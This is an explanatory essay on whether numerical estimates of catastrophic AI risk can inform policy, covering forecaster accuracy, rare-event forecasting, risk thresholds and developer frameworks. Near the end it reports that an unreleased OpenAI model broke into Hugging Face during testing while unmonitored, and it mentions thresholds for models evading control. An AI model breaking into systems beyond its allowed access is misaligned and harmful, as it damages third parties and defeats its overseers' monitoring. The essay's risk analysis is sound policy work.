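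Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. On four questions about AI test results, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had also given much lower estimates of catastrophic risk from AI than experts had.

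The forecasters' underestimates of AI's test scores are not enough reason to correct their risk estimates upwards, because forecasters can still overestimate how much those scores matter in practice. In the laboratory trial, forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did.

Accuracy on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of skill with small probabilities. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. If an epidemic does not happen, a forecaster who gave it 0.3% scores 0.000009 and one who gave it 1.5% scores 0.000225. If the same two people give the eventual winner of an election 60% and 61%, they score 0.16 and 0.1521. The one-percentage-point difference on the election affects their average scores about 37 times as much as the fivefold difference on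 the epidemic, so a good average score is almost no evidence of who is right about the epidemic.

### AI forecasters and rare events

The same problem applies to AI forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. However, the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024, so the institute had to adjust statistically for differences between the questions they answered and later ones. The institute cites this result as some reason to trust the AI models' catastrophe forecasts in AIRO.

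Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its paper *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their answers, although they normally forecast and update better in teams. It also notes that the forecasts of an earlier AI model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. An AI model that copies market prices can do well on questions about interest rates or football, but it has few prices to copy for questions about an engineered epidemic.

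AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly that no set of past events resembles human extinction caused by AI. It acknowledges that resemblance is a matter of degree, since analysts always have to decide which past events are similar enough. The objection is weaker for cybercrime than for loss of control.

Researchers can sometimes test a forecasting method on rare events that they can produce in large numbers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to predict how often an AI model will misbehave after release, for example by giving dangerous chemical information. The method measures how the risk from the worst queries grows with sample size, then extends the trend. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true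 value.

This tests extrapolation from common events to rare ones. Analysts of wars and epidemics can seldom run such a test. But a factor of ten is twice the fivefold difference between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the test covers only a model's behavior, not the resulting harm.

### Forecasts that have expired

Some older forecasts of catastrophic attacks have passed their deadlines. In 2005 US Senator Richard Lugar surveyed specialists in weapons proliferation about the chance of attacks somewhere in the world within ten years. On average, they gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack, 33% for a biological attack and about 30% for a chemical attack. No nuclear attack took place. Whether a biological attack did depends on whether the definition includes the letters containing the poison ricin that people posted to US officials in 2013, which killed nobody. A chemical attack did take place in 2013, when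 sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus.

In 2015, Boddie and colleagues published a Delphi study in *Science* in which experts estimated the chance of a large-scale biological attack within a decade. The average was about 58%, but individual answers covered almost the whole range from 0% to 100%. The decade ended in 2025 without any publicly known attack of this kind.

A decade without an attack is only modest evidence that the experts' 58% estimate was too high. The chance of such a decade was 42% if the true probability of an attack was 58%, and 95% if it was 5%, so the likelihood ratio is a little over 2 to 1 in favour of the lower figure. Five consecutive forecasts of 58%, each followed by a decade without an attack, would raise the ratio to about 60 to 1. Survey organisers therefore learn more by repeating the same question for decades than by running a single survey, provided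 they keep the definition of an attack fixed.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes combining long-range and short-range questions in the same tournaments, so that participants remain accountable for accuracy. This helps only if the short-range questions are relevant to the long-range ones. For example, someone's forecast of the next laboratory trial is a better test of their estimate of epidemic risk than their forecast of hydrogen prices.

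### Whether separate estimates fit together

Analysts can find errors before any catastrophe happens by comparing estimates, since estimates that contradict one another cannot all be right. For instance, the 77 forecasters' estimate of 0.3% conflicts with the 1.5% given by the earlier panel of 46 experts. The earlier panel was assuming that AI matched top virologists on a written test, which o3 has since done. The panels also differed in their members and their definitions of harm.

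The two panels nearly agree about practical skill. The first gave a median risk of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the second gave 1.3% if half of novices completed the trial's core tasks. They therefore disagree mainly about what the written test implies. The trial supports the second panel on this point, because participants with AI had o3 among their available models and still did no better than those without AI.

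The 77 forecasters' answers were less consistent with each other. Before the trial, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. Yet when the forecasters were asked to assume that 25% would succeed in 2026, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. Like the earlier panel, they may have treated the assumed result as a sign of fast AI progress or of danger in general.

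Righetti's model provides a separate check on how much the risk should rise. If AI makes STEM graduates and everyone else five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, and nothing else changes, the risk calculated from his rounded values rises 2.2-fold, from 0.17% to 0.38%. The forecasters estimated a 2.3-fold rise, from 0.3% to 0.7%, for a similar fivefold gain. This agreement is encouraging, but some forecasters may have read Righetti's work, and two methods can agree on the ratio even if both have the wrong baseline.

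### Sensitivity analysis and near misses

In a sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. This shows which measurements would be most useful, but not whether the model is right. In Righetti's baseline, halving STEM graduates' laboratory success rate lowers the yearly risk only from 0.17% to 0.15%, while halving that of biology PhDs lowers it to 0.11%. A trial with experienced biologists would therefore test the baseline better than one with novices, although METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Novices matter more in his AI case, where STEM graduates account for most of the risk.

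Near misses and failed attempts are more common than catastrophes, so counting them can distinguish between competing estimates much sooner. Under one assumption about unskilled attackers, Righetti's values imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year to start an epidemic. Suppose a critic thinks the true figure is a tenth of that. A year without any attempts has a 7% chance under Righetti's values and a 77% chance under the critic's. After about 15 months without an attempt, the likelihood ratio would reach 20 to 1 in the critic's favor. Reaching the same ratio by observing no epidemics would take 247 years.

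This test works only if someone notices the attempts. If the authorities detect one in ten, the same test takes about 13 years. If they do not know what share they detect, a low count could mean either few attempts or poor detection. Better reporting can also make near misses appear to rise when the danger has not changed. Even a perfect count would test only how often people try, and estimating the chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic would still depend on expert judgment.

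### The chance that the model is wrong

Sensitivity analysis can't reveal an error in something the model leaves out. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argued that this possibility often matters more than the model's own result. If A means that the argument behind an estimate is sound, the probability of a catastrophe X is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

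A risk assessment usually reports only P(X|A), the probability of event X if argument A is sound. When that figure is tiny, as in Fouchier's estimate for accidents in his influenza laboratory, the total probability of X depends mostly on the chance that the argument is seriously flawed. Making the original calculation more precise then barely changes the total.

Even careful experts can miss such flaws. In 1954, US physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release about 6 megatons of energy, but it released 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Checking the arithmetic or varying the model's inputs would not have exposed the mistake, because the model did not include that lithium's reaction.

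The argument has much less effect on larger estimates. If an analyst's model gives 0.3% a year and there is a 1% chance that the true figure is 1%, the overall estimate rises only to 0.307%. The argument matters far more when a developer tries to show that a risk is below 1 in 100,000. A regulator might assume a risk of 0.3% if the developer's model is wrong. In that case, the chance that the model is wrong must be less than about 1 in 300 for the overall risk to stay below 1 in 100,000, even if the model puts the risk at zero.

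Few models of human behaviour deserve that much confidence, but independent analyses can help. If two analyses each have a 1 in 20 chance of a serious flaw, and those flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 400. Estimates of AI risk often share sources, so their flaws may not be independent.

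## Whether the estimates can serve as policy thresholds

A regulator who enforces a risk threshold has to turn an uncertain estimate into a yes-or-no decision. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still help a health ministry decide how many masks to store. But if the same estimate determines whether a company may release a product, the company has a reason to dispute or influence it.

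The harm therefore needs a fixed definition. Righetti's model covers only epidemics that are started by one to five people and kill more than 10,000. A limit on all deliberate epidemics would need a different estimate, and a developer could exploit any mismatch between the limit and the model.

Two teams with the same evidence should also usually reach the same verdict. Suppose two-thirds of teams produce estimates within a factor of ten of the true risk, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If an AI model's true risk is ten times the limit, about one team in six will estimate that it is below the limit. A developer that commissions five independent teams and submits only the lowest estimate would then have a 58% chance of passing.

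A developer can also influence a single estimate. Righetti's model multiplies six factors, so lowering each by 30% makes the result 8.5 times lower, and none of the six changes would look unreasonable on its own. Regulators can make this harder by appointing the analysts or by setting the inputs that don't depend on the AI model, such as the number of potential attackers. Regulators also need a rule for handling uncertainty.

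### Median, mean or 95th percentile

In Righetti's AI case, the median yearly probability of an epidemic is 1.05%, with a 90% interval of 0.15% to 13%. He does not report a mean, but a roughly lognormal distribution with this spread has a mean of about 3%. The table compares the three figures with invented limits on the total yearly probability.

| Limit | Median (1.05%) | Mean (about 3%) | 95th percentile (13%) |
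|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | Narrowly broken | Broken | Broken |
| 2% a year | Met | Broken | Broken |
| 5% a year | Met | Met | Broken |

The first verdict in the table depends on rounding, because Righetti's summary gives the median as 1.0%, exactly at the limit. It also depends on whether the limit covers total risk or only the risk that AI adds. Subtracting the 0.15% baseline leaves 0.9 percentage points of added risk, which would meet a 1% limit. The 11 reviewers' median estimate of 0.6% also meets the 1% limit, and their upper figure of 3.3% is below the 5% limit that Righetti's upper figure exceeds.

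The median is the easiest of the three statistics to agree on, but a regulator who uses it ignores how large the risk could be if that estimate is wrong. The regulator would treat two AI models with a median of 1% the same, even if their upper estimates were 2% and 50%.

Using the mean solves this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose mean estimates when it adopted safety goals for reactors in 1986. For engineered epidemics, however, about 40% of the mean comes from the possibility that the yearly probability is above 13%, so whether the risk exceeds a threshold would depend heavily on the part of the distribution with the least evidence behind it.

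Comparing the 95th percentile with the limit puts the burden on the developer to show that a high risk is unlikely. But it also rewards overconfidence. An analyst with a median of 1.05% can pass a 5% limit by reporting a 95th percentile below 5%, while an analyst with the same median who acknowledges more uncertainty may fail. Developers also can't reduce the uncertainty about attackers' intent, however thoroughly they test their models.

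### Dividing a limit among developers

The invented limits apply to society's total risk, but a regulator usually has to approve or block one AI model at a time. Aviation regulators can set a limit per flight-hour because one aircraft's failures rarely depend on another's, so the risks roughly add up. An attacker needs only one AI model, so the risks from similar models do not add up this way.

Suppose the baseline probability of an epidemic is 0.15% a year. Either of two similar AI models from different developers would raise it to 1.05% on its own, and both together would raise it to 1.10%. Adding the two separate increases gives 1.8 percentage points, nearly twice the true increase of 0.95. If each developer instead treats the other's model as part of the baseline, each reports an increase of only 0.05 points, and the remaining 0.85 points are attributed to neither.

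The Shapley value is a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint total. It averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could arrive. Model A adds 0.9 points if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its share is 0.475 points. Model B's share is the same, and the two shares add up to the full 0.95. The method is hard to apply because the regulator needs a risk estimate for every combination of models, and twenty models have more than a million combinations.

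Equal shares are simpler, but they shrink quickly as the number of companies or models grows. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, expected its rules on the most serious risks to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, they warned that the act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of AI models. If a societal limit of 1 in 10,000 a year were divided equally, each share would be 1 in 100,000 for ten companies but 1 in 3 million for 300 models. No existing method can show that a model's risk is that low.

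Equal shares also ignore differences in safeguards. If nine developers block dangerous requests and a tenth publishes a model that anyone can download and modify, attackers will use the tenth developer's model. The total risk could exceed the limit while the other nine use almost none of their shares. The regulator can't correct this by reducing the tenth developer's share, because people will already have copies of the model.

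A regulator could avoid dividing the societal risk limit among developers by requiring the same safeguards for every AI model above a certain capability level. The limit would then help determine how strict those safeguards should be, and no developer would have to prove its own share of the risk.

### What current rules and policies require

The EU code comes closest to requiring a risk estimate. Developers that sign it commit to modelling each systemic risk and estimating the probability and severity of harm. A systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable AI models. Developers may express the estimate as a range of percentages and euros, but they may also use a word such as "moderate".

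Under the code, developers decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing their model with risk tiers that they define themselves. They have to base the tiers on capabilities and may add risk estimates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk they consider acceptable, but have to fix their criteria in advance. This stops them from relaxing the criteria just before a release. They also have to judge both each risk separately and a model's overall systemic risk, but the code doesn't limit the combined risk from different developers' models.

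California's SB 53 sets severity limits but no numerical probability. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "foreseeable and material" risks that an AI model will materially contribute to an incident exceeding those limits for casualties or damage. Two developers' models could both contribute to the same incident, so the law does not divide responsibility between developers.

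The incident must also involve the AI model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A ransomware attack that criminals direct with AI's help therefore falls outside the definition, however much it costs. Most of the losses in SaferAI's ransomware models would not count towards a catastrophic risk under this law.

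In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with the Californian and EU rules. The framework adds a second definition of harm, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion, which is much lower than the one in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. However, it expresses these estimates as capability tiers, and calls its decision on whether a model has reached a tier "a holistic judgment".

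Righetti's work shows why a threshold that specifies severity but not probability is hard to apply. He concluded that AI in his scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm because it would cause an expected 12,000 additional deaths a year, which he valued at about $100 billion. But OpenAI's definition concerns the size of a harm if it happens, and every epidemic in Righetti's model is large enough to qualify, even if the yearly probability were one in a billion. The definition therefore gives no basis for deciding whether a probability of 1% a year is too high.

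Anthropic's policy has had a similar gap. Jackson and colleagues reproduce the cyber threshold from version 2.2, a 2025 version that Anthropic has since revised. That threshold refers to an ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks".

| Text | Severity | Maximum probability | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developer estimates it | None | Developer's own tiers, based on capabilities |
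| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | None | Developer's own capability thresholds |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | Capability thresholds |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | None | Capability tiers and overall judgment |
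| Anthropic, version 2.2 (cyber) | No figure | None | Capability threshold |

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its Preparedness Framework to a new AI model, Astra. Under the framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI is then supposed to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In early August, the company said it could not rule out this level of capability and slowed work on Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1, after more tests, that the model met the threshold.

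At both stages, OpenAI gave Astra's capabilities as its reason. No AI developer or regulator appears to have published a decision that depended on a computed probability of harm.

OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes two signs of growing risk: the early evidence about Astra and a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

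OpenAI may have good reasons for the rewrite, since most of the framework dated from 2023. Still, a policy only weakly constrains a company that can change it just as a model reaches the highest level. Replacing the capability threshold with a maximum probability would not fix this, because the company could change that too.

### The case for binding limits

Some researchers want regulators to enforce numerical limits directly. Touzet and colleagues describe a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Developers would have to write down their assumptions, which outsiders could challenge one by one. The limits would also apply to harm itself rather than to capabilities, which are at most one cause of harm. Jackson and colleagues add that people can tell they are approaching a threshold only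 if it is quantitative.

The history of nuclear regulation offers some support for starting with poor estimates. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its estimates, which the commission partly rejected in 1979. Regulators kept improving the method and later set a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

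The comparison has limits, because reactor analysts could collect failure rates for valves and pumps. The 1975 study was also better at identifying dangerous failures than at calculating total risk. It found that apparently minor faults contributed more to risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident four years later began with such faults.

Touzet and colleagues examined five mature industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all of them use deterministic rules as well as probabilities. Such a rule might require a system to survive the failure of any single part, however unlikely that failure is. Developers can't yet offer similar guarantees for AI models because they don't understand how the models work internally. AI safety would therefore have to depend more on numerical limits than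 aviation safety does, even though the estimates for AI are much weaker.

### Using estimates to choose capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The uncertain risk estimate would affect the choice of capability threshold, but people would not have to argue about the estimate again at every release.

For example, in Righetti's rounded estimates, the baseline risk is about 0.17% a year, and each percentage point added to STEM graduates' laboratory success raises the risk by about 0.04 percentage points. If the tolerable total is 0.3% a year and nothing else changes, the regulator can allow a gain of about 3 percentage points in a laboratory trial.

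The capability threshold is uncertain because the risk model is uncertain. If potential attackers are a third as likely to try as Righetti assumed, the permitted gain rises to 18 points. If they are twice as likely to try, the risk exceeds 0.3% even without AI's help. Testing would also be difficult, since the 2025 trial with 153 novices had a confidence interval about 17 points wide, far too wide to detect a gain of 3 points.

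A company that chooses a capability threshold without estimating risk still faces these problems. Under Righetti's values, a company that permits a gain of 10 points accepts a risk of about 0.57% a year, whether or not it calculates that figure. With a threshold of 3 points, it would accept much less risk. Any choice between the two thresholds includes a judgment about how much risk is tolerable.

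Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that people often agree on a precaution without agreeing on a probability. One expert may want safeguards at a 5-point gain because attacks are likely, and another because safeguards are cheap. But the right threshold can change even when AI models do not. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. If more people start trying to make biological weapons, a company that keeps its old threshold accepts more risk than before.

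### Ranking risks, and rejecting the probabilities

A more cautious approach is to use the estimates only for comparisons, as Murray and colleagues recommend for their cybercrime models. Analysts could compare two safeguards without knowing the total risk, because errors common to both estimates largely cancel out. Such comparisons may be enough for a government with a limited budget.

However, the errors cancel only when the estimates being compared share the same inputs. A government deciding whether to spend more on countering engineered epidemics than cyberattacks needs two separate models, and one estimate could be ten times too high while the other is ten times too low. A ranking also cannot show whether any of the risks is acceptable, because even the lowest could be too high.

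Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, go further and argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI-caused extinction. They see neither comparable past events nor an established theory from which to derive the risk, which leaves only forecasters' personal judgments. They add that governments need better justification to restrict people's freedom, since reasonable people can reject the forecasts. They favour policies that would help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible.

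This argument is weaker for harms that have loss records or involve steps researchers can test. A government that refuses to use a number must also still decide whether to allow a model's release, and in doing so it accepts either the risk of releasing a dangerous model or the loss from delaying a harmless one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof belongs to those who want to restrict a technology, but deciding how much proof to require is also a judgment about risk.

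Rough estimates can help identify which kinds of policy are worthwhile. By Righetti's valuation, a safeguard that prevented half of the 12,000 additional deaths would be worth about $50 billion a year. If it cost $1 billion a year, it would be worthwhile unless his model overstated the added risk more than fiftyfold. The same safeguard at $40 billion a year would be a poor choice if the model overstated the risk by a factor of two.

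Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for highly uncertain safety decisions and for harms that are hard to express in money. It also doesn't settle who should bear the risk when a company gets most of the profit and the public suffers most of the harm.

### Limits designed for weak estimates

Regulators can write limits that depend less on the absolute level of risk, for example by capping the factor by which AI multiplies it. In Righetti's model, AI multiplies the yearly probability of an epidemic by seven. The factor is six with the median answers of all 11 reviewers, and three with those of the six subject-matter experts. All three factors exceed a cap of two, although the corresponding estimates of total risk fall on different sides of a 1% limit.

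European transport regulators use a related principle, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. In AI, however, the baseline risk can rise with each release, so total risk can grow without any model breaking the rule.

A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI's biological threshold measures how much an AI model helps novices relative to the tools available in 2021, and one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Thresholds set as multiples of a baseline also need a minimum absolute risk. Otherwise, the rule would forbid doubling a one-in-a-billion risk and would not work for new kinds of harm with a baseline of zero.

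Regulators could also use wide bands, with stricter safeguards for each tenfold increase in estimated risk. Small differences between estimates then matter less, except near the edge of a band. Righetti's median of 1.05% and his reviewers' 0.6% are fairly close but would fall on opposite sides of a boundary at 1%. A band system works better if safeguards tighten gradually, so that a small difference never decides between full release and a ban.

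The EU code requires a safety margin but lets developers choose its size. They have to consider possible improvements to the AI model after testing, ways around its safeguards, and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. In Righetti's AI case, the 95th percentile is about twelve times the median. Requiring the median to be at most a twelfth of the limit would give the same result as comparing the 95th percentile with the limit. With a 5% limit, the median could be no higher than about 0.4%. If the regulator fixed the margin in advance, an analyst could no longer meet the limit by reporting a narrower interval.

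When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it applies a margin by treating the model as if it has. It did this with Astra in August, several weeks before it confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold. This margin is easier to apply than one on the probability of harm, but it covers only uncertainty about the tests, not uncertainty about what attackers would do with the capability.

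An estimate can also trigger a review instead of a ban. Under the EU code, developers have to reassess their safety policies at least every 12 months, and sooner after serious incidents or near misses that suggest their risks are unacceptable. They also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. A regulator could add a requirement that an independent team examine any AI model whose estimated risk exceeds a tenth of the limit.

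Such a trigger can tolerate much larger errors than a limit can. With teams as inaccurate as those in the earlier example, an AI model whose true risk was ten times the limit would be judged to be within the limit about one time in six, but would avoid review only about one time in 44. A model whose true risk was a hundredth of the limit would face an unnecessary review about one time in six. Whether catching more of the dangerous models justifies the unnecessary reviews depends on how long a review takes and whether the developer has to wait for the result before release.
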